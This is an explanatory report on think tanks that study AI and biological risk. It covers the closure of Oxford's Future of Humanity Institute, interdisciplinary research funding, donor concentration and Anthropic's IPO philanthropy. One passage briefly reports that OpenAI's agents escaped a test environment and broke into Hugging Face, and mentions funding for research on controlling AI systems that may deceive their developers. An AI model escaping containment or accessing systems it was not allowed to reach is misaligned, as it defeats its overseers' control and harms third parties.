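The record of the 2017 scan is mixed. It listed human genome editing as relevant within five years, and the Chinese researcher He Jiankui soon announced the birth of twins with edited genomes. The group also listed reusable "platform" technologies for responding quickly to new diseases, but expected them to take more than ten years to matter. That timing was badly wrong, because by May 2020 many of the candidate COVID-19 vaccines came from such platforms.

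Critics of the Delphi technique say that it makes opinion look like measurement. In its defence, Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-running health exercise accurate on 14 of 18 issues. They also cite an early comparison in which their version of the method did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Wintle co-wrote that comparison, so independent tests would be welcome. Researchers still use the format. *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, published in 2026, presents ten issues that 18 specialists chose through a similar procedure.

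### Does combining disciplines pay?

Interdisciplinary proposals do worse in at least one large open competition for research money. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which supports basic research in every field. Unusually, the data included rejected proposals.

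Applicants had to describe each project with official field codes and give each code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues arranged the 1,238 codes in a kind of family tree and borrowed a formula that biologists use to measure the diversity of species. A project in a single field scored 0. One that divided its effort evenly between very distant fields scored close to 1, so a biologist working with an artist would score higher than a biochemist working with a geneticist. If *p* is the chance of success and *d* is this distance, their fitted line is:

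log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.355 − 0.403*d*

The chance of funding is about 20.5% for a project in one field, 17.4% at a distance of 0.5 and 14.7% at the maximum distance. The disadvantage remained after adjusting for the main research field, the type of university and the number of investigators. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so the disadvantage seems to come from mixing fields and not from having a large team.

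The data do not show whether the reviewers were unfair or the proposals were weaker. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge how a project will combine its parts. Bromham and colleagues suggest finding reviewers with experience of several fields, but allow that the proposals may differ in average quality. For institutes on technology risk, the result matters mainly when they apply to general research councils, because a donor who wants work on AI and biology together presumably sees the combination as an advantage.

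Once funded, researchers who combine fields seem to publish less but attract more attention. Leahey reports a study of about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at 52 American university centres that work with industry. She and her co-authors scored each article from 0 to 1 by how many fields its references drew on and how far apart those fields were. A scientist whose score was 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer articles over a career and received 6.2% more citations. A difference of 0.10 is large on this scale. *Prominent but Less Productive*, an earlier draft by Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), gives averages of 0.65 for biotechnology and 0.53 for electrical engineering.

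Interdisciplinary scientists' citations also varied more from one article to the next, so they had more failures and more successes. An institute that publishes six reports a year may find this variation harder to accept than a university with a thousand researchers.

Leahey and her co-authors looked for the cause of the lower output and found no sign that journals took longer to review interdisciplinary articles, although they had review times for only two journals. The delay seems to arise earlier, during the research. Scientists who kept working with the same partners lost less output. Those who wrote separate papers in several fields, without combining them in one paper, lost none, which fits the idea that combining fields is what lowers output.

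Joining a research centre apparently did not ease the trade-off in interdisciplinary work, where researchers publish less but are cited more. Leahey and colleagues compared articles from the five years before and after each centre's founding, and found that the loss of output was no smaller afterwards and the gain in citations no larger. Founding an institute may therefore not solve the problem.

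Academics who belong to institutes are more positive. *A study of faculty perceptions and engagement with interdisciplinary research* (Bolger, 2020) reports survey responses from 209 members of three of the sustainability institutes. On average across the three, 84% said membership had given them more chances to work outside their discipline than their home department would have. Both findings could be right, because meeting a collaborator is much easier than finishing a paper with one. But only a quarter to a half of those invited completed the survey, and people who like collaborating were probably more likely to join an institute.

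When Bolger asked members to choose the three most useful kinds of support, 81% chose seed funding (small grants for starting joint projects), 67% chose an open, collaborative environment, and only 19% chose shared office space. In his interviews, however, a few academics warned that colleagues may invent superficial partnerships to get the seed money.

All this research measures grants, papers, citations or opinions. None of it tests whether combining disciplines makes advice to governments more accurate, even though these institutes exist mainly to give that advice. The main reason to combine disciplines on a question like AI and biological weapons is still that no single discipline can answer it.

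### Careers run by single disciplines

Lower output matters for academic careers because departments usually hire and promote within one discipline, and their committees look for articles in that discipline's journals. Even if every journal treated interdisciplinary work fairly, a computer scientist who spends three years learning enough virology to write one good paper on AI and pathogens may seem to such a committee to have published very little, and in the wrong journal.

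The risk is greatest for young scholars. The scholars Leahey describes already had tenure or permanent posts when they began their second training. One advised others to have "a willingness to look stupid", but that is harder on a two-year contract.

The most direct remedy is to change the criteria for promotion. At one of the institutes in Bolger's interviews, academics can choose whether the institute judges them by disciplinary or interdisciplinary criteria. The institute can offer this choice because it includes its own teaching school. Most university institutes can only try to persuade the deans to change the criteria, and a university's general employment rules can limit them further, as Oxford's hiring restrictions limited the Future of Humanity Institute.

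Joint appointments, in which a department and an institute share a post, are popular but may not save time. In Bolger's survey, 39% of respondents put them among the three most useful forms of support. Yet Leahey and colleagues cite a study of Stanford University in which academics published less after taking a joint post. Someone in such a post may have to satisfy two sets of colleagues.

Institutes can reduce the drawbacks of working across disciplines in less formal ways. They can keep successful teams together, since people who have worked together before lose less output. They can also let a junior researcher publish part of a project as an ordinary paper in her own field, alongside the joint report, so that her department has work it knows how to judge.

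Independent nonprofits such as GovAI partly avoid the problem because they set their own promotion criteria and do not need a department's approval. But some of their researchers will want to return to universities, where committees will again ask for journal articles. An institute that wants them to have that option must give them time to write those articles, even when officials are waiting for a report.

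## Why did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute close?

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, after nearly nineteen years. FHI had been shrinking since 2020, when its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring staff or raising money. It had enough money at the time, with a large part of a £13.3 million grant still unspent. FHI most likely closed because its relationship with the faculty had broken down, and both sides seem to have contributed to the breakdown. However, nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty might describe events differently.

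### From a three-year grant to forty staff

In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, recounts how Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher at Oxford, made his case to the university's fundraisers. A small part of the gift funded him and a few others for three years.

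One of Bostrom's first recruits was Anders Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience and later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, FHI at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They took on some work mainly to pay the bills, and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship. FHI produced 40 journal papers in about its first twenty months.

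In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that far surpasses human intelligence, and much more money followed. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from an American charity in 2015, and later €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about ten times what Martin's school at Oxford had given FHI between 2006 and 2012, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the faculty's history.

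FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Its researchers did not have to teach and over time felt less pressure to publish in journals. Oxford gave them a famous name and a supply of doctoral students from law, zoology, medicine and other fields. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, later said that the institute had benefited from Oxford's prestige and would add more to it than it had taken.

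In return, FHI had to accept Oxford's rules on pay and appointments. It found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, a serious handicap for an interdisciplinary institute. Sandberg also blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and the later freeze, for the large unspent part of the 2018 grant.

### The freeze and the closure

*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival. Many of the threats involved administrative obstruction, and the list included a hiring freeze. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began the following year. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, but it could not replace most of those who left. GovAI, its largest team, broke away in 2021. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration, left that month, and the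 faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university altogether, though some were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. None of the plans worked, and in late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure from a university IT worker who told him to return his computer.

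### Who was to blame?

Former staff mostly blame the faculty's bureaucracy. Their best-known example is that one administrator, Carrick Flynn, had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could spend a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. FHI's staff joked that this amount of work should be a unit called "the Oxford". Flynn confirmed the figure and wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion below Pablo's (2024) post on *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

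A more serious example dates from the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, who had led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Philanthropists offered to pay, but according to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. An institute that studies emergencies can hardly work like this. But both stories are better evidence that the university was slow than that it was hostile to FHI, since a slow administration may treat everyone the same way.

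Other former staff put more of the blame on Bostrom. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI manager, expected that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship would prove the biggest single cause. He also thought FHI praised administrators for working absurdly long hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary. His experience was of the earlier years, when he believed the relationship could still be repaired.

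Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but told Ough that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

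FHI also annoyed the university in small ways. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. FHI probably made a bigger misjudgement when it asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received, and a university might understandably resent a donor's advice on how to run one of its institutes.

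Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and made serious mistakes in how it communicated with other parts of Oxford. This admission carries some weight because he had good reason to defend the institute.

The two sides also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals", while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's large grants probably widened this difference. When FHI had little money, it had to write papers that philosophers could respect. Grants with few conditions let it work on whatever it thought important, and it hired many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Some insiders also had doubts about the research. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told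 Ough that a good part of it was of low quality.

The difference in values had existed since 2005, so it cannot alone explain why the freeze came in 2020. In 2018, FHI received its largest grant and started its programme for young researchers, and the philosophy faculty got a new chair. Several staff told Ough that relations got worse after the chair arrived. The chair declined to comment. The chair's effect is hard to separate from that of FHI's rapid growth, which would have strained the faculty's small administration under anyone.

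The scandals came too late to have caused the freeze. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. Its founder was a prominent effective altruist, and some FHI staff had travelled to the Bahamas that summer, while he was planning large donations there. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur in describing how most people would hear that claim. He published the email himself with an apology that called it disgusting. In the apology he also wrote that he was no expert on whether genes contribute to such differences between groups. Some FHI staff were among those who criticised the apology.

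Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere. He says that when he later asked, the university told him the email had not influenced the decision to close FHI. Even so, the affair probably hurt FHI's chances of survival. During the suspension Bostrom, who was FHI's director, could not contact his colleagues, and the university reportedly refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

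### What Oxford has said

Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that begins, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". The university added that it had decided to close FHI after such consideration, that the institute had made an important contribution to an emerging field, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work.

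The statement does not mention the freeze, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty and Ough to the university. Oxford also does not explain what was wrong with FHI's structure, or why it preferred closing the institute to moving it to another faculty.

Bostrom reports that the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is plausible, since an institute with dozens of staff and frequent new projects is a lot of work for a philosophy faculty. But by 2024 FHI was much smaller than at its peak. The freeze had also made it harder for FHI to employ its own administrators, who could have taken on some of the work.

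### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty as FHI, offers a useful comparison. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, drawing on philosophy, economics and psychology. The two institutes studied some of the same subjects, including existential risk and AI, and shared a building from 2021. Open Philanthropy funded both and records two grants to GPI totalling £2.4 million.

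The Global Priorities Institute could still hire during FHI's freeze. Its *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) advertised a four-year post in the Faculty of Philosophy. The advertisement counts against the idea that FHI was merely caught in a general pandemic hiring freeze. It also suggests that the faculty could work with an institute close to effective altruism.

Unlike FHI, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did what academics expect. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt describes it as focused on academic research that informs decision-makers. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and its junior economists went on to institutions such as MIT and Stanford. FHI's supporters could reply that GPI had an easier task because FHI had already made some of these subjects respectable.

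Good relations and journal articles may have spared the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) a freeze, but it too closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. GPI's website doesn't include a reason. Ough's book, published that year, still described GPI as having survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

Oxford continued to work on AI after closing FHI. Within four months, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with entirely different staff and more emphasis on classical philosophy. The lab was still active in 2026, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the lecture that he reproduces in Clark (2026), *Import AI 458*. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4.25 million over four years, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for a programme on technical AI governance. Oxford therefore does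 not seem to have objected to the subject or the donor.

### Sandberg's advice and the trouble with short contracts

Sandberg ends his report with advice for anyone who wants to start a similar institute. He recommends taking university politics seriously and finding friendly insiders who can explain each side to the other. He also recommends replacing informal habits with more structure as the institute grows, which he thinks FHI did badly. He considers long-term funding with few restrictions on topic more valuable than a large sum. FHI's experience supports this, since it could not spend much of its largest grant.

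His most disputed advice concerns contracts. FHI usually hired researchers for two or three years, because dismissing someone at Oxford was, he writes, "basically impossible". The short contracts let it take chances on unusual people. He estimates that it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, and believes the system favoured people who loved the work over those who mainly wanted a career.

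In the discussion below Pablo's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts also put off mid-career academics, especially those with families. He argued that such people could contribute a great deal to an institute but would never leave a permanent post for a temporary one, and he did not think this made them careerists. His objection seems right, because the field needs experienced virologists and computer scientists as well as promising graduates. Sandberg's system works better for people in their twenties, who have less to lose.

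Short contracts also made FHI more dependent on the faculty. If all 40 staff had been on contracts averaging two and a half years, 16 contracts would have expired each year. If FHI had extended 30% of them, it would have needed about 11 new people a year to stay the same size, and each appointment had to go through the faculty. Once hiring stopped, FHI could shrink without Oxford dismissing anyone. Without extensions, every two- or three-year contract in force at the end of 2020 would have run out by the end of 2023.

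## Who pays for them, and on what terms?

Governments pay for most of RAND's work, but private donors support most of the younger institutes that specialise in AI risk. One donor, Coefficient Giving, supplied about 70% of the traceable philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. The terms of funding determine who chooses the research questions and how soon an institute must lay off staff if a funder withdraws.

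| Source | What the money buys | Usual duration | What the institute may spend freely | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | A stated study by a stated date | One study, sometimes under an agreement of up to five years | Almost nothing | Work can halt within days |
| Research council | A project that academics proposed | About three to five years | Very little | Researchers' jobs often end with the grant |
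| Endowment | Nothing in particular | Indefinitely, if the institute spends about 5% a year | Most of the yearly payout, unless donors restricted it | The payout shrinks gradually if markets fall |
| Large foundation | A project, or the institute's work in general | One to three years | Everything under a general grant, little under a project grant | The institute finds another funder or shrinks |
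| Company | Work on a subject the company cares about | A year or a few years | Varies | The institute loses the programme, often after a change in company strategy |
| Individual donor | Anything from a named programme to no stated purpose | Often a single payment | Often everything | The institute lives on what it has saved |

### Government contracts and research grants

RAND earned $426.2 million from contracts and grants in the year to September 2025, about three-quarters of its total income, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies paid 92% of the American part. Each contract sets out the work, its stages and the deadline for the final report. Federal contracts also cover overheads such as offices and accountants, at rates that RAND negotiates with the Defense Department. But a team that finishes a study early cannot spend the leftover money on studying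 a danger that no agency has asked about.

An agency can also end the work abruptly. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank that did technical analysis for the office, lost every task it had there. According to the CBS News report *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, the institute's president told staff that it could not keep them all. Its leaders had worried about the contracts for months but had thought this outcome unlikely.

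Research councils give academics more say, since academics propose the projects. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) received €2 million this way from the European Research Council. The drawback is the competition. In the Australian data, roughly four out of five proposals failed, and interdisciplinary ones failed even more often.

US federal science agencies committed $112.6 billion in project grants in fiscal year 2025, 24.1% less than the year before, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. Research contracts across the government fell by 23.0%. Congress then largely rejected President Trump's proposed cuts for 2026, but his administration still reduced spending by cancelling grants, GovExec (2026) reported. The cuts were uneven, and research contracts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on AI standards among many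 other things, more than doubled. None of these figures isolates research on AI or engineered viruses, so they show that institutes are at risk but not how much they have been harmed.

RAND laid off 192 people in October 2025 (Casuso, 2025, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*), more than 11% of its workforce (Briefly, *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*). Its spokesman said only that RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier. RAND's income from contracts and grants had hardly changed over the previous year, while its expenses had risen by 17%, to $544.4 million. RAND may have cut staff because it had grown faster than its income, although fear of future federal cuts could also have played a part.

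### Living on savings

An endowment is money that an institute invests and spends slowly. RAND's board normally spends about 5% a year of the investments it controls, based on their average value over the previous three years so that one bad year in the markets doesn't force sudden cuts. In fiscal 2025 it also took a special payment. The two payments came to $10.7 million, or 2% of RAND's expenses.

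Resources for the Future (RFF), an environmental economics institute in Washington, has a much larger reserve for its size. RFF's *Financial Reporting* lists a reserve fund of $56.2 million at the end of fiscal 2025 and a 2026 budget of $16.25 million, so the fund could in principle pay for about three and a half years of work. RFF still got over 74% of its 2025 operating revenue of $18.8 million from grants and contributions.

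Institutes on AI risk would need very large gifts to live off endowments. At a payout of 5% a year, GovAI would need about $240 million to cover its 2025 spending. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years also have little reason to endow an institute, because most of the money would stay invested during the years they worry about most.

### Coefficient Giving

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Later that year it partnered with GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent of GiveWell in 2017. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures provides most of the money. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to show that it now worked with many donors.

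Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Much of its money goes to causes such as malaria and the treatment of farm animals.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for AI safety, security and the training of new people. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

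Some of Open Philanthropy's grants are core funding, which isn't tied to a project. For example, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* recommended £4 million over three years for the centre, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy also promised to match whatever the centre raised elsewhere, up to £3 million. Matching encourages an institute to find other donors, but even if the centre raised the full £3 million, 70% of the resulting £10 million would still come from Open Philanthropy.

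In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, to research ways of controlling AI systems that may deceive their developers. The following July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* calls their work the closest thing to an independent audit of the incident. The grant meant that a team already existed when the incident happened, whereas no ministry could have commissioned the investigation in November.

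Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks this is a natural role for philanthropy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments would not move as fast and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. His argument is strongest for new institutes, which have no record to show a government agency, and weaker for permanent ones, because a donor can lose interest long before the danger has passed.

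Coefficient has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Speed suits a field in which a model can be out of date within months, but with fewer people approving each grant, fewer can notice a bad idea.

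Bigger grants make institutes more dependent on renewal. Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given over the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and unless it finds other income, it will need another grant of about that size after the three years to keep the people it has hired.

### Single gifts and company money

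The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, received one of the largest gifts in the field. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog. FLI describes the donation in *Finances* as "large and unconditional". In 2023 FLI took in only $624,714, and Buterin's gift covered most of what it spent beyond that. Its audited expenditure in 2025 was $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other organisations.

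The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. He has since distanced himself from it, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. He reportedly said that he had expected FLI to raise no more than $25 million by selling the tokens he gave it, but that they eventually brought in about $500 million. He also reportedly said that FLI had moved towards cultural and political advocacy. A foundation with such doubts could decline to renew its grant, but Buterin had already handed over the money, so FLI could carry on.

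Gifts on this scale are rare. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity concerned with how AI systems cooperate, has an income of around £2 million a year. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows that nearly all of it comes from donations.

AI companies also pay for research and advocacy, usually on subjects they have chosen. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. That money may support an economist with a good proposal on employment, but a virologist would need another funder. In 2026 Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. GovAI doesn't need company donations because foundations fund it.

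### How concentrated is the money?

Besides Coefficient, the main AI safety funders in a compilation from August 2026 are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
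|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | |

Economists often measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. The same can be done for donors, where *s* is each funder's share of the total:

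*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

A single funder would give an *H* of 1, and two equal funders would give 0.5, so dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. *H* is about 0.54 for 2025, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders, and about 0.38 for 2026, equivalent to 2.6. The field becomes less concentrated even though Coefficient more than doubles its giving, because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation grows faster.

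These are one compiler's estimates, mostly from public information. The 2026 figure for Longview, for example, is double its total for the first half of the year. Some money appears twice, as when Coefficient funds a group that makes its own grants, and two small funders have no estimate for 2026. The totals cover all philanthropic work on AI safety, much of it technical research, so funding for think tanks alone could be more or less concentrated. Coefficient also seems to count multi-year grants in full when it commits to them, which would overstate what institutes can spend in 2026.

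The broad result for 2025 does not depend much on the exact figure for the largest funder. If we use Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of $400 million, its share is 70% and *H* is 0.51, equivalent to two equal funders.

A large donor can have good reasons for dominating a field. Coefficient was funding AI safety in 2015, when few others would, and it employs specialists who can compare hundreds of proposals. But a change in its priorities can affect a whole category of institutes. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding work on whether digital minds could suffer and many Republican-leaning think tanks, among other things. Each decision may have been sensible, but the organisations affected had few other places to apply. Coefficient has encouraged other donors to support work that it is badly placed to fund.

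RAND depends heavily on a few donors for its gifts, though not for its income as a whole. Gifts almost tripled in fiscal 2025, to $96.7 million, and at most a quarter of that came without restrictions. One donor, whom the accounts do not name, had promised about 68% of the gifts that RAND was still waiting to receive.

### Why some institutes avoid American money

Most of the large funders are American, which is awkward for a think tank that advises another government. Nearly all of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese, so if a British institute recommends lighter rules for them, a minister's opponents will ask who paid for the advice. If it recommends stricter rules, the companies can say that a foreign billionaire is trying to write British law.

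Such suspicion already exists in other areas of policy. Centre Think Tank's *Following the money* (2025) examines how undisclosed American money may influence British debates about climate change and welfare benefits. An openly declared grant for work on pandemics is different, but a busy politician may not make the distinction. Many think tanks outside the United States have avoided money from Good Ventures so as not to appear to be under American influence.

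This protects their reputation, but they give up access to most of the philanthropic money in the field. They have to rely on local donors and their own governments, and a government is hardly a neutral funder for an institute that may want to criticise it. Other institutes have decided that the money is worth the criticism that comes with it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and GovAI both advise British officials, and both have taken grants from Open Philanthropy.

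### Two sudden losses

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It supported work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks, and by September it had committed about $160 million. Some people left their jobs to start projects, expecting the money to last.

FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. More applicants then competed for the remaining donors' money, so good proposals that might have succeeded a year earlier failed. Lawyers for FTX's creditors also tried to recover grants that had already been paid. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to hand over nearly $27 million. A careful institute would now ask where a donor's money comes from as well as how much there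 is.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington that promoted strict AI safety laws, failed more slowly. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money to continue.

A former employee blamed both CAIP's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly, and funders who demanded more of advocacy than of research. The former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. American law partly explains this small share. It tightly restricts what private foundations can pay towards lobbying, and donors get no tax deduction for gifts to groups that mainly lobby. Funders also fear that clumsy campaigning could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, which would be hard to reverse.

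Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the funders were too cautious or judged CAIP correctly. Either way, a think tank can raise money for a report on an AI law more easily than an advocacy group can to get the law passed. This gives organisations a financial reason to present themselves as research institutes, even if lobbying would do more for their cause.

### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate sources of charitable money:

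- The company gave 5% of its shares to its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion at the close on November 23. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start paying out.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by one estimate, and the company would add roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. It matches pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.
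- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price. These pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled on recipients or dates.

The first two sources together were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95, and about $144 billion two trading days later. Even 1% of the lower figure would be more than two and a half times what the known AI safety funders gave in 2025. But nobody knows how much will go to AI risk, and much of it may go to global health, local charities or other causes.

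Coefficient could handle some of any charitable windfall from Anthropic's IPO. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation".

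TNW argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on those companies' share prices, so it could shrink just when the need for scrutiny grows. This is a real danger if shares fall because of an accident or a scandal. If they fall because AI progress has slowed, the need for scrutiny might fall too. In both cases, institutes would have to cut staff at the same time and could not easily turn to one another's donors.

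A shortage of people who can assess proposals may also delay the money. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, but late that year it had only three grant investigators. Coefficient still names staff time as the main limit on its work. Donors who cannot find advice may leave their shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give an immediate tax benefit but need not pay anything out in a given year.

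Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. An institute that hires now because it expects donations from them will need other money to pay salaries until then.

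## Does the money change what they say?

Donors seem to influence which questions think tanks study, and which think tanks grow, more often than they dictate conclusions. The evidence comes mostly from nuclear policy, American regulation and medicine. Apparently nobody has yet done a similarly systematic comparison of what AI-risk institutes publish and who funds them.

### Four ways a donor can shape research

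Suppose a government is considering a rule that AI companies must test new models for biological dangers before release, and a rich donor wants the rule. The donor's money could affect what institutes publish in four ways:

- Dictation: the donor tells an institute to endorse the rule, or to drop a report that criticises it.
- Choice of questions: the donor pays for a study of how to test models, and nobody pays for a study of whether testing would prevent any attacks.
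- Self-censorship: researchers who doubt the rule soften a paragraph or pick another topic because they hope for a second grant. The donor may never know.
- Selection: the donor finds institutes that already favour the rule and gives them money to expand.

When a funder dictates what an institute says, there may be evidence, such as an email or a researcher's resignation, but other kinds of influence often leave none. Eliza Lockhart of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says influence through policy organisations is particularly hard to detect because there may be no clear transaction.

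Selection is especially hard to recognise from published reports. Imagine ten equal institutes that each publish ten reports a year. Four favour the rule, so 40% of the reports do. The donor then triples the size of those four. They now publish 120 reports a year while the other six still publish 60, and 67% of all reports favour the rule, though no author has changed a view. In general, if a share *s* of reports favours a rule and a donor multiplies the output of the institutes behind them by *k*, the new share is:

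*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

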